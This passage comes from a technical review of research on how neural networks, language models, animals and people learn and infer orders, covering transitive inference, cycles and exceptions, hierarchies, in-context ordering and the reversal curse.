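C and F moved although neither was on screen. C did not move in runs where the network had never seen it with D, nor did F in runs where the network had never seen it with E. Items with stronger traces also moved further. This is good evidence that the network makes these revisions through the traces, but it comes from comparing runs with different histories. Blocking the traces would be a more direct test.

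The traces barely resemble the activity that the items produce when they appear, with correlations below 0.1. A neuroscientist who searched a brain for repeats of the original patterns could therefore miss this process.

To test joining, the team gave the network ten trials on ABCD, ten on EFGH and four on D and E. The network then judged most pairs across the two lists correctly, although its training had never included joining lists. It did worst on pairs next to the link, especially C and D, as monkeys do. As a control, the team replaced the four linking trials with one trial on E and F. The network was then well below chance on close pairs across the lists but very accurate on distant ones, as expected for unjoined lists from the table of ranks above.

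Two of the 30 training runs produced networks that lacked these traces and adjusted only the items on screen. These networks judged untaught pairs within a single list slightly less well than the others, and they failed to join lists. Both kinds of network compare ranks, and tests of ordinary transitive inference hardly distinguish them.

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) simplified the idea to find out which parts are needed to join lists. Its networks have no recurrent connections, and a separate small network produces the learning signal. They trained on single lists of eight items and then had to join two lists of four. The test used pairs across the two lists, leaving out any with A or H. A network that ranked each list but never joined them would get only about a quarter of the untaught pairs right. AutoHebb scored 92% with one learning signal and 98% with two. The best other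 model, a Hebbian network without this kind of learning signal, scored 84%, and the models without Hebbian learning scored between 50% and 73%.

Levine and colleagues then removed components until the networks failed. One layer of plastic weights was enough to learn a single list. It gave each item a rank, compared two items by subtracting their ranks, and updated only the ranks of the items on screen. Joining two lists seemed to need a second set of plastic weights to record which items had appeared together. When an item appears, this larger network reactivates the items that appeared with it earlier and combines the outcomes associated with all of them into a rank.

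The larger network therefore computes part of an item's rank from stored pairs when it is queried. A learner needs more than a table of answers to join two lists, but it doesn't have to store a finished ranking.

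## What happens when a relation has exceptions, cycles or branches?

The orders so far contained no contradictions, but many real relations do. In Texas Hold'em poker, an ace and king of different suits are more likely than not to beat a jack and ten of the same suit. The jack and ten are favored over a pair of twos, and the twos are favored over the ace and king. No scale can represent this cycle. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) points out that a transitive model of rock-paper-scissors must similarly get one of the three rules wrong.

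### Storing a cycle

Psychologists call the rock-paper-scissors problem transverse patterning. Every item wins one pair and loses one, so neither reward history nor rank helps, and the learner has to know which two items are present. In Cheng and Lippl's model, a pair's score is the difference in rank plus a correction for that pair. Here all the ranks stay at zero, so the score is just the correction. A penalty on the weights makes the scores smaller but never reverses an answer, because no difference in rank opposes the correction.

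Pair-specific memory may depend on the hippocampus. *Hippocampal activity during the transverse patterning task declines with cognitive competence* (Leirer, Wienbruch and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that hippocampal damage impairs transverse patterning in people, rats and monkeys. The researchers also recorded 52 people choosing between coloured discs, and found stronger hippocampal signals in those with better verbal memory, regardless of age. But they had told everyone the rule beforehand and analysed no comparison task, so the recordings don't show where the brain stores the pairs. The hippocampus must also do more than store pairs, since Dusek and Eichenbaum's rats kept their premise pairs but lost the order. People with schizophrenia, which often involves an abnormal hippocampus, tend to have trouble with both kinds of task. However, most of those in *Facilitation of Relational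 Learning in Schizophrenia* learned transverse patterning with training.

A network could also store a cycle by giving each item two coordinates that place it on a circle, much as some language models arrange the months. If rock, paper and scissors are at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the network scores each pair by the sine of the angle from one item to the other, every winner scores 0.87. The network doesn't have to memorize particular pairs, but it has to multiply the two items' coordinates, which is harder than subtracting one rank from another.

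Comparison scores can also contain a cycle and still give a consistent order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any set of comparison scores into a linear part and a cyclic part. Suppose the linear part has A beating B by 1, B beating C by 1 and A beating C by 2, while the cyclic part has A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by 1. Together, they have A beating B by 2, B beating C by 2 and A beating C by 1, so the order is still A, B, C. C beats A only if the cyclic part is more than twice as strong as this. A network may therefore be using more than ranks even if its answers are perfectly transitive.

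### One exception in a list of nine

Cheng and Lippl designed a task that needs both ranks and pair memory. They taught the eight neighbouring pairs of a nine-item list, with item 1 at the top, and one exception, that item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 now form a loop, with an ordinary section on either side (1 to 3 and 7 to 9). A good learner should remember the loop and still rank items within each section. It should also rank items across sections, so that 3 beats 7, because the taught pairs lead from 3 through 4, 5 and 6 to 7, but not from 7 back to 3.

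A network that only compares ranks gets the sections right and ties the three items in the loop. Most networks can also memorise pairs, and their ranks then do something that neither pure rank comparison nor pure lookup would suggest. These are the ranks that Cheng and Lippl's formula gives without a penalty on the weights, where α is the conjunctivity factor:

| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
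|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Inside the loop the ranks run backwards, with 6 above 5 and 5 above 4. Training first pushes 4 down and 6 up, because item 4 beats only 5 and loses to both 3 and 6, while item 6 beats both 4 and 7 and loses only to 5. A network that has only ranks eventually undoes this, because it must also fit 4 over 5 and 5 over 6 as well as it can. A network that can memorise pairs fits those two pairs with corrections instead, so its ranks stay backwards.

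Cheng and Lippl explain the same result by the cost of the weights. Suppose the network uses corrections only inside the loop. The ranks must then fall by 1 at each step from item 1 to item 4, and again from item 6 to item 9, but the network is free to choose how high each of these runs sits. Two choices are extreme:

| | Ranks of items 1 to 9 | Sum of squared ranks | Corrections for 4 over 5, 5 over 6, 6 over 4 | Sum of squared corrections |
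|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ranks | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 10 | 2.5, 2.5, −2 | 16.5 |
| Smallest corrections | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 28 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

With the smallest ranks, the network treats the items as two separate lists that both start at 1.5, so item 3 (−0.5) loses to item 7 (0.5). With the smallest corrections, item 3 easily beats item 7. Training produces a compromise between these solutions, in which the loop stays nearly flat when α is small and the two runs move towards each other when α is large.

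An exception about items 4 and 6 can therefore make a network misjudge 3 and 7. Item 4 has moved down, so 3 can move down too and still rank above it, and training on the pair 2 over 3 pushes 3 down. Item 7 moves up for the mirror-image reason. Items 3 and 7 tie when α is one-third, and 3 loses when α is larger. A ReLU network, with α of about 0.15, still ranks the pair correctly, but by a margin of 0.30 instead of the 0.70 it would have without the exception.

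Even that network makes a mistake that Cheng and Lippl don't count. They score only pairs within and across the two outer sections, which leaves out untaught pairs that join an outer item to one in the loop, such as 3 and 6. The taught pairs lead from 3 down to 6 and not back, so 3 should beat 6, but according to the formula, 3 loses once α exceeds about 0.13.

The length of the list matters too. Solving the model's equations for other lists gives the value of α at which the item just above the loop stops beating the item just below it:

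| List | Exception | Fails when α exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 items | 5 beats 3 | Never, for α below 1 |
| 9 items | 6 beats 4 | 0.33 |
| 11 items, with two more outside the loop | 7 beats 5 | 0.17 |
| 11 items, with two more inside the loop | 8 beats 4 | 0.31 |

Adding items outside the loop does far more harm, because a longer run is harder to keep away from zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions*, Cheng and Lippl (2025) report from simulations that generalisation on the seven-item list requires α below 0.3. The comparison of 2 with 5, an item outside the loop with one inside it, fails at an α of about 0.28.

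### Regularisation makes the errors more likely

Engineers penalise large weights because this usually helps a network with new cases. Here it does the opposite. If p is the strength of the penalty, as in the earlier formula for the ranks, item 3 loses to item 7 in the nine-item list whenever

3α + 2p > 1.

A ReLU network therefore answers incorrectly once p passes about 0.28. The penalty changes the ranks in the same way as a higher α, with or without an exception, but it can reverse an answer only when there is an exception.

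A heavier penalty also damages memory. With α at 0.15 and p above about 1, the network no longer answers correctly that 4 beats 5 or that 5 beats 6, but it still gets the exception right, that 6 beats 4. The penalty has weakened its pair memory, so its answers follow the ranks, and the ranks inside the loop agree with the exception. Testing only the exception would therefore miss the errors on the other two pairs.

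### The same errors in language models

Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions on the same four language models (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion), again using sports teams and poker hands. They trained all the weights (in the two smaller models only), just the final layer, or a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. On the clean nine-item order, LoRA generally did worst, but neither LoRA nor final-layer training produced systematic errors (accuracy below 50%), regardless of the strength of the penalty or the number of weights LoRA added.

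With the exception included, the models mostly did better than chance on pairs within each section, but on pairs across sections some models did well and others were systematically wrong. As the penalty on the final layer grew, accuracy on 1 against 3 declined but never fell below chance, while accuracy on 3 against 7 did. Among pairs inside the loop, only 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 ever fell below chance, and accuracy on both fell faster than on the exception. When all the weights were trainable, adding two items outside the loop hurt more than adding two inside it. The theory predicts all of these results.

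The agreement with the theory is least surprising for the final layer, since training one layer with a penalty is nearly the regression that the theory describes. The results from training all the weights are better evidence, because the network could then have changed how it represented the items. LoRA fits the theory less well, because adding fewer weights often improved accuracy on the loop, even though it might be expected to act like a stronger penalty. Cheng and Lippl also measured only the models' answers, so the backwards ranks remain an inference.

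It seems fair to call these answers errors, even though a relation with one exception could have others. Cheng and Lippl drew sets of real poker hands whose taught pairs matched the task, including the exception, and worked out which hand would win each untaught pair. In most cases the hands followed the order both within and across sections, so a model that lets 7 beat 3 would usually be wrong about poker too.

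### Branches

A scale fails for a different reason when a relation has branches, because any two different numbers rank their items, even cousins in a family tree. Two numbers per item are enough to fix this. Take one branch with P above Q above R and another with S above T above U, and write two lists:

- P, Q, R, S, T, U
- S, T, U, P, Q, R

One item is above another only if it comes earlier in both lists. P is above Q because it comes first in both, while P and S are unrelated because their order differs between the lists. The same method works for any family tree. Both lists place each parent before its descendants, but one takes the children from left to right and the other from right to left. A compact code for branches therefore exists, but training won't necessarily find it.

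*Boule or Baguette?* studies how branches affect networks that answer at once and networks that first write out a reasoning trace. The task has B separate branches of D items each, and the question is whether one item leads to another. The number of branches is the task's breadth and their length is its depth. One-layer transformers had to judge pairs further apart than any in their training. The trace listed every other item on the second item's branch before giving the answer. H is the width of the network:

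| | Direct answer | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as breadth grows | Falls as 1/B² | Stays level |
| Greatest depth the network can learn | Grows as H | Grows as √H |
| Greatest breadth the network can learn | Grows as H² | Grows as H² |

Breadth hurts direct answers because the network learns associations between particular items on a branch, and these can fail at distances absent from training. With a trace, the final step is the same at every distance: the network checks whether the first item appears in the list. But a deeper branch makes a longer list, which dilutes the signal from the one relevant item. Handling twice the depth requires a network twice as wide for direct answers and four times as wide with a trace.

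This is weaker evidence about order than it appears. In almost all the pairs with the answer "no", the two items came from different branches, and testing reversed pairs from the same branch was left for later work. A network could therefore succeed by recognising which items share a branch, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks seemed to do, without representing which comes first. The trace also isn't chaining in the earlier sense, because it contains the whole branch whatever the question.

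Larger models show a similar trade-off on logic problems. *Boule or Baguette?* also fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true or false, with or without writing a formal proof first. Depth was the number of distinct steps in a proof, including dead ends, and breadth was the number of distinct statements of a given size. On problems that needed longer proofs than those in training, writing a proof tended to help when the statements were varied but hurt when they were uniform and the proofs were long. On one set of problems about fitting pigeons into holes, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better without proofs. Models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems they often never reached an answer. They had all learned to copy a fixed style of proof, so a model that has learned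 through trial and error how long to reason might do better.

### Hierarchies that a probe can read

Language models learn many branching relations in training, such as which cities are in which countries. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for these relations in four Llama and Qwen models. Given the words "Osaka is part of", a model turns its internal state for Osaka into one for Japan. The team approximated this computation with a separate linear map for each level of each hierarchy, then ran the map in reverse to get a direction for "part of Japan". They identified a city's country by finding the country direction that best matched the city's internal state. To test whether the model used these directions, they subtracted "part of France" from the internal state for Paris, added "part of Germany", and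 checked whether Germany became a more likely answer than France.

They fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa, using only facts the model knew. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels:

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent read correctly | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
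| Edit changed the answer | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |

Within a domain, a linear map can recover much of the hierarchy, and the model often relies on the same directions. A map fitted on one domain often recovered the hierarchy of another fairly well, but edits based on it rarely worked. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the parents of organisms correctly 80% of the time, while only 12% of the edits succeeded.

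These maps also don't show that the model represents the hierarchy as a transitive relation. Each level has its own map, so the levels can contradict each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method read India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region. For a dolphin, it read cetacean at one level and fish at another. The best results needed 150 to 250 dimensions, far more than the two numbers a tree requires in principle, though those dimensions must also encode which country or species is meant.

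In a tree, the depth of each item below the root resembles rank. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, fitted linear probes for depth and for the distance between items while models traced paths through small trees. Removing the directions that the probes found lowered a reasoning model's accuracy about as much as removing the six main directions of its activity while it reasoned. On larger trees, the same probes still recovered distance well, but predicted depth correlated with true depth at only 0.2 to 0.3. The model's code for distance seems to be more stable than its code for depth.

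### Where a tree comes from

A network can arrange items in a tree without training on any statement about the tree. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities with made-up names and gave them properties, some shared by four entities and some by two. They mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. After this training, but not before, a clustering method recovered the whole tree from the internal states of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The models also extended a new property of one entity to its closest relative more readily than to others. This preference disappeared when the entities shared no properties.

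With the same amount of training data, larger models in each family generally showed less of this preference. They also memorised the individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suggest leaves less pressure to use the shared structure. This suggested trade-off resembles the one in Cheng and Lippl's model, where easier memorisation weakens the ranking, although nobody has measured a conjunctivity factor in these networks. The shared structure faded once the training text stopped mentioning the entities. Models that had learned one grouping also learned a conflicting one less well than fresh models did.

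Tree-like arrangements may not even require shared properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces them to how often words appear near each other in text. In word2vec, a much simpler method that learns a vector for each word from its neighbours, the first principal components separate the broad branches of a taxonomy and later ones separate finer branches. Large language models show the same pattern. A tree in a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model can reason about category membership, because word co-occurrence in its training text could have produced the tree.

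## Can models infer an order stated only in the prompt?

In most of the experiments so far, the network learned the order in training and stored it in its weights. A prompt can also state an order that is new to the network, such as the heights of eleven people with common names. Whether the network can then work out the order of pairs that the prompt doesn't compare depends on its earlier training.

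### Copying instead of inferring

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* tested this with small transformers that had two layers of eight attention heads. Each training prompt listed the neighbouring pairs of a freshly shuffled order, and the question was about one of them. Accuracy on these pairs jumped to almost perfect after about 12,000 training steps. The network stayed at chance on non-neighbouring pairs without an end item, such as B and D. It did better on pairs that included A or G, the two ends of the order, but a model can answer those by counting each item's wins in the listed pairs.

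The network had learned to find the question in the prompt and copy the answer beside it, using a mechanism called an induction circuit. Suppose the prompt contains BC followed by its answer, +1, and the question is also BC. In the first layer, an attention head copies a description of each pair to the position of the answer that follows it, so the position holding +1 also carries "BC". In the second layer, another head compares the question with these descriptions, finds the match and copies the +1. If the question is BD, and that pair isn't in the prompt, the second head finds no match.

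The researchers checked this by disabling heads. One of the eight second-layer heads was essential, although it did little matching itself. When they kept only that head and one other in the second layer, accuracy was higher when the other head attended more strongly to the matching answer. A full transformer, with the processing layers that this simplified one lacked, failed on distant pairs in the same way.

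This failure is arguably not a mistake, because the network could answer every training question by copying, and nothing in the training showed that the relation was transitive. When the team added distant pairs to the training questions, the network learned to judge the inner pairs too, though without a distance effect.

Training on a task that contained no orders also produced a network that could infer an order from its prompt. Each prompt in this task gave 12 examples of an input x and an output Wx, with a little noise and a new W every time, and the network learned to predict outputs. The team then tested it on orders without further training. The network judged untaught pairs better than chance, did better on pairs that were further apart or included an end item, and had no induction circuit. This is probably because it had learned to fit a weighted sum to whatever is in its prompt,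 and fitting one to neighbouring pairs ranks the items. So a network can compare ranks without storing the order in its weights.

### A number line or a circle

The same team tested whether a hint about geometry would help large language models solve relational reasoning problems. The problems came from ReCogLab, a generator that Andrew Liu, Henry Prior and others published in 2025. Each problem consists of comparisons among 20 items, followed by a question about two of them. The team used a thousand problems of each of four kinds: real items in their true order of size, real items in reverse order, real items in shuffled order, and meaningless strings of letters and digits.

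The team asked each question in three ways: with no hint, with an instruction to imagine the items on a number line from smallest to largest, and with the same instruction but a circle instead of a line. Models had to answer yes or no, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. According to the main text, the number line beat the circle in six of seven models, all but the smallest, Gemma 1B. The appendix lists nine models and omits Gemma 1B. The number line's advantage was greatest when the prompt reversed or shuffled the real order. For reversed orders, it also grew with model size within the Gemma family.

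These results are weak evidence that the models build a scale from the prompt. They compare a sensible hint, the line, with a misleading one, the circle, so some of the difference could come from the circle hurting performance. The team also examined the internal activity of only the small transformers, so the language models may not represent the order as a line even when the prompt describes one.

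### The cost of ranking a new order

Russin and colleagues support their prediction of ranks for familiar orders and chaining for new ones by counting steps. In a new list of nine items, ranking everything means reading eight premises and then making one comparison, or nine steps in all. Chaining reads only the premises along its path. If two items are d steps apart and not neighbours, half of the walks go straight from one to the other in d steps. The other half go the wrong way and reach the end of the list after (8 − d)/2 steps on average. The expected number of steps is therefore

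(8 + d)/4,

which is 2.5 for items two steps apart and 3.5 for items six steps apart. For a single question, chaining is always cheaper.

Learning the ranks becomes more efficient than chaining if the same order is used for enough questions. With ranks already in memory, each question takes one step, whereas chaining takes 8/3 steps on average over the 21 pairs that exclude the end items. If learning the ranks takes L steps, the two methods have taken the same number of steps after 0.6 × L questions. In the example that Russin and colleagues use, L is 160, so using ranks takes fewer steps in total after 96 questions.

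This argument doesn't account for memory use and assumes that a new order comes with only one question. A learner that could read eight premises and store the resulting ranks would save steps from the fifth question onwards. The team's prompts for language models contain one question each, so they don't test this.

The argument also doesn't fit transformers well, because a transformer processes every premise in the prompt before it answers anyway. Russin and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might still fail to compute ranks while doing so. It may have too few layers for such a long calculation, or the method may be hard to learn. The second reason seems more likely, because the network trained on regression had only two layers and could still judge untaught pairs from a seven-item prompt.

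### Forty people and two tests

The team tested its prediction on 40 people, who had to say which of two everyday objects some aliens preferred. For 100 trials, each person judged neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven pictures and received feedback. On 90 of those trials the screen also showed a row of clues, each with one picture above another. Afterwards everyone took two tests without feedback:

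| | Familiar pictures, clues hidden | New pictures, full clues shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as distance grows | Rises | Falls |
| Response time | 1.7 to 3.3 seconds, no clear trend | From about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 for the most distant pair |

The response times are better evidence for chaining than accuracy is. With new pictures, a person who read off the answers that the clues state for neighbouring pairs and guessed the rest would also be less accurate on distant pairs, but would have little reason to take three times as long over the most distant one. The response times were also more consistent. Of the 40 people, 39 took longer over more distant pairs of new pictures, while only 22 showed both expected trends in accuracy.

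However, people had some help with chaining. The instructions included a worked example of linking clues together, and everyone practised on questions that needed several clues.

### The reversed distance effect in language models

Russin and colleagues gave a similar pair of tests to 22 openly available language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The familiar orders ranked countries, US states and cities by population, animals by weight, and countries by area, and the prompt contained no comparisons. For the new orders, the team assigned random heights to 11 common first names, or random populations to 11 invented cities, and listed the ten comparisons between neighbours in the prompt in scrambled order. The questions covered only the middle seven items, because some models did much better near the ends of the order.

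Four of the 22 models did no better than chance on the familiar orders, and the team set them aside. Fifteen of the other 18 became more accurate with distance on familiar orders and less accurate with distance on new ones. Among all 22, 15 were less accurate on new orders at six steps than at one.

The models gave these answers directly, without written reasoning, but the answers are weaker evidence for chaining than they appear. The calculation includes neighbouring pairs, whose order the prompt states. An induction circuit alone would produce a reversed distance effect, with near-perfect accuracy at one step and chance accuracy at every greater distance. The weakness of the familiar test is that a model may have read the populations of Spain and Belgium as numbers, and so not needed to infer their order from neighbouring pairs. The rise in accuracy shows that the model compares quantities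 it knows, but is little evidence of how it learned them.

The written reasoning is more convincing. When models could reason before answering, 18 of the 19 with usable estimates needed more text for new orders than for familiar ones, and more for distant pairs than for close ones. The team also read what two of the models wrote. Connecting two items d steps apart takes d − 1 inferences, such as combining "A above B" with "B above C". On new orders, both models wrote out at least 90% of the required inferences within 512 tokens (word fragments) at every distance.

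Even when models write out their reasoning, the reversed effect depends on how they reason. The team trained small transformers to write out a chain of premises copied from the prompt, and these needed more steps for distant pairs than for close ones. Other networks learned to write each new conclusion instead, such as "B is above D" and then "B is above E", and needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs.

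Two earlier studies, by Rane and others (2025) and Wu and Deng (2025), reported instead that language models given an order in the prompt show the ordinary distance effect. The results might differ because of end items, which make distant pairs easier and which Russin and colleagues left out.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

A prompt can also contradict common knowledge, for example by stating that a dog is heavier than a horse. Psychologists use the term "content effect" for people's lower accuracy when they reason about statements that conflict with their beliefs. Russin and colleagues asked 99 people to read eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight, and then say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The participants had not practiced linking statements, so this experiment avoids a weakness of the experiment with aliens.

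Forty-nine people read true statements. They typically answered in 1.9 seconds and were more accurate on animals further apart in the order. The other 50 read statements that followed a shuffled order. They typically took 10.3 seconds, and they became slower and less accurate as the distance grew. Where the shuffled order contradicted the real one, they answered about 76% of neighbouring pairs correctly and between 56% and 61% of the rest. Most of that drop occurs between one step and two, as copying would predict, so the evidence for chaining is again mainly the response times.

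The language models had the same difficulty. The team gave all 22 models the five familiar orders, either as they really are or in reverse, and told them to rely only on the comparisons in the prompt. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and order, direct answers were more accurate when the prompt agreed with reality. Models that knew an order well also tended to do worse when the prompt reversed it.

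Accuracy on reversed orders rose as the models got more room to reason in 98 of the 110 combinations, and by at least ten percentage points in 89. But the models sometimes still relied on prior knowledge when reasoning. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B had to work with US states in reverse order of population. It built two correct chains from the prompt, then joined them by asserting that Texas is above Kansas, which is true in reality but was not in the prompt.

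### Two mechanisms

If rank comparison and chaining are separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to damage either one without damaging the other. Russin and colleagues tested this in small transformers and in Qwen3-32B by either erasing the rank direction or disabling the attention heads that read the premises. They disabled 2 of the 32 heads in each small transformer and 32 of the 4,096 in Qwen3-32B.

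| | Familiar order, direct answer | Order in the prompt, answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank direction erased | Less accurate | Little change |
| Premise-reading heads disabled | Little change | Less accurate |

Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. It rules out the simpler explanation that one task is more fragile and suffers from any damage.

Part of the pattern was inevitable, though, because heads that read comparisons have nothing to contribute when the prompt contains no relevant ones, and invented heights have no stored ranks to erase. Reversed orders are a fairer test because the model has both a stored order and a stated one. In the small transformers, erasing the rank direction stopped the stored order from influencing direct answers but left answers after reasoning largely intact. Disabling the heads that read comparisons made answers after reasoning much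 worse.

The results for Qwen3-32B are less complete. Inverting the rank direction pushed accuracy below chance in the small transformers, as rank comparison predicts, but not in Qwen3-32B. Writing a different order along the direction shifted Qwen3-32B's direct answers only slightly. Erasing the direction therefore shows that the model relies on information along it, but the model probably uses other information too. Each condition had only 90 questions, so the standard error is about five percentage points for accuracy near chance. Disabling 16 heads impaired reasoning only for the US states, so the team disabled 32 instead.

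### Drugs and brain damage

Russin and colleagues compare these results with the effects of brain damage. In 1999 Waltz and others reported that patients with prefrontal cortex damage could not put names in order when the premises were scrambled. This resembles what happened when Russin's team disabled the premise-reading heads. They compare the loss of the rank direction to Dusek and Eichenbaum's rats, which failed on the pair B and D after surgery around the hippocampus.

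A drug study suggests that the two mechanisms also compete. In 2006 Frank and others gave people midazolam, a sedative that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before teaching them a five-item order. These people later did better on untaught pairs than people who had not received the drug (p = 0.03). One interpretation is that reasoning from remembered premises reduces the need to learn ranks, so people who can't remember the premises learn the ranks better.

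To imitate the drug, Russin and colleagues disabled the premise-reading heads in ten networks while training them on a fixed order. Afterward, the networks did better on untaught pairs from that order and worse on new orders. But disabling random heads hurt performance on new orders about as much, and it also raised accuracy on the inner pairs, though by less. Disabling the premise-reading heads helped more than disabling random heads in 8 of the 10 networks for pairs with an end item and in 7 of 10 for inner pairs. The team had chosen the training settings after looking at three of the networks.

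These comparisons with the brain are suggestive at best. The drug study had only 11 people per drug condition, and studies of patients with damage to one region are usually small too. The comparisons also conflict. Explicit memory is generally thought to depend on the hippocampus, so midazolam should disrupt the same structure as the surgery on the rats. Yet the drug improved judgements of untaught pairs and the surgery impaired them. The two results could be reconciled if rats and people use the hippocampus differently in this task, but neither study shows that they do.

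### The reversal curse

With facts about separate things, models usually generalise better from the prompt than from learning in the weights, though the experiments with small transformers might suggest the opposite. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When the training sentences gave the description first, the model later supplied the right name for 97% of the descriptions. When they gave the name first, the model never produced the right name from a description, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. Models could reverse a fact when it was given in the prompt.

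Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting and fine-tuning more carefully by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material both ways. On the invented celebrities, the model was almost always right when the whole training set was in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but prompting still did better. It also did better on syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Fine-tuning beat chance on the syllogisms, perhaps because some of the right conclusions follow from word associations alone.

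The cause seems to be the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that when a model trained to predict text from left to right reads "A is B", it learns to predict B from A but is not trained to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse facts at zero, so the right answer scores the same as every wrong one.

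Small transformers that learn an order in their weights avoid this problem because they are trained on each pair in both orders and only have to choose between two given items, not produce one themselves. Shaki and colleagues' Llama model, which was at first shown only true statements, also failed on neighbouring pairs in reverse order.

### Does repetition explain the difference?

Perhaps learning in the weights generalises well when the network sees one order repeatedly, and badly when it sees each fact only a few times. Some evidence supports this. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 different orders of the same items, each with its own cue, and varied how common each order was. When all 100 were equally common, the networks did well on new orders in the prompt but poorly on the trained ones. When one order dominated completely, the reverse was true. When the most common order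 made up roughly 61% to 92% of training, the same networks did well on both. Their participants changed in a similar way within 100 trials. At first, they were less accurate on questions that required linking more clues, but later the number of clues hardly affected their accuracy.

Accuracy depended on consistency as well as repetition. It fell as the team fine-tuned networks on more orders, up to ten, and fell faster when the orders contradicted each other about the same items than when each order had its own items.

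Repetition does not eliminate the reversal curse. It persisted when Berglund and colleagues gave 30 paraphrases of every fact, and when Lampinen and colleagues repeated each made-up comparison in ten training examples. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. To fix it, they trained on the text backwards as well as forwards, which supplies the missing direction.

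A better explanation is that items in an order are connected. In a seven-item list, B appears with both A and C, so assigning B a single number helps with both pairs. A bias toward small weights favours these shared ranks. An invented celebrity appears with only one description, and nothing else in the training data depends on either. The made-up comparisons are hardly better connected, since the 100 statements used 28 different comparison words, an average of fewer than four statements per word.

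Lampinen and colleagues found some support for this using a hierarchy of 110 categories, which they based on real animals and objects but gave nonsense names. After fine-tuning on articles about the hierarchy, the model reversed facts better than chance, although putting the articles in the prompt still worked better. They suggest that related facts can also help the model reach the answer. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, both facts could help it associate eagles with birds.

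Repeated exposure isn't necessary for ranks either, because the network trained on regression compared ranks in orders it was seeing for the first time. So repetition may explain why a learner stores an order instead of working it out each time, but not why some stored facts generalise and others don't. A direct test would give one model the same long list of neighbouring pairs, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and vary the number of repetitions. Lampinen and colleagues matched their data but didn't test such a list. Russin and colleagues compared language models on real countries and invented heights, which differ in much more than repetition.

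A model can also use its prompt to improve what it later learns through fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training data, write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and add them to the data for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model often did better than the original model did with all the training data in its prompt. Because the model makes these inferences once, before fine-tuning, answering later questions takes less computation.

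The model may still store the extra conclusions as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to restore hidden words, which gives practice in both directions. When the made-up comparisons were reversed, a BERT model named the right item 60% of the time and a Gemma model 17%. Both scores fell to 0% if training never hid the first item.

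In the models that succeeded, the representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two as separate entries, though a nonlinear link remains possible. That would be pairwise lookup with an extra entry for each reversed fact, and correct answers in both directions would not reveal it.

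## How do language models encode sizes, numbers and months?

Language models learn many orderings in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict ordinary text. Researchers didn't choose the comparisons in that text, so they can't divide pairs into taught and untaught ones as they do in the seven-item test. Instead, they rely mostly on probes and interventions.

### Dates and places

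Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict either a place's latitude and longitude or a date from the model's activations at the end of each name. On names left out of training, the probes for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in location for places around the world, 84% for the death years of historical figures and 89% for the release dates of songs, films and books. They explained only 36% of the variation in location for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better.

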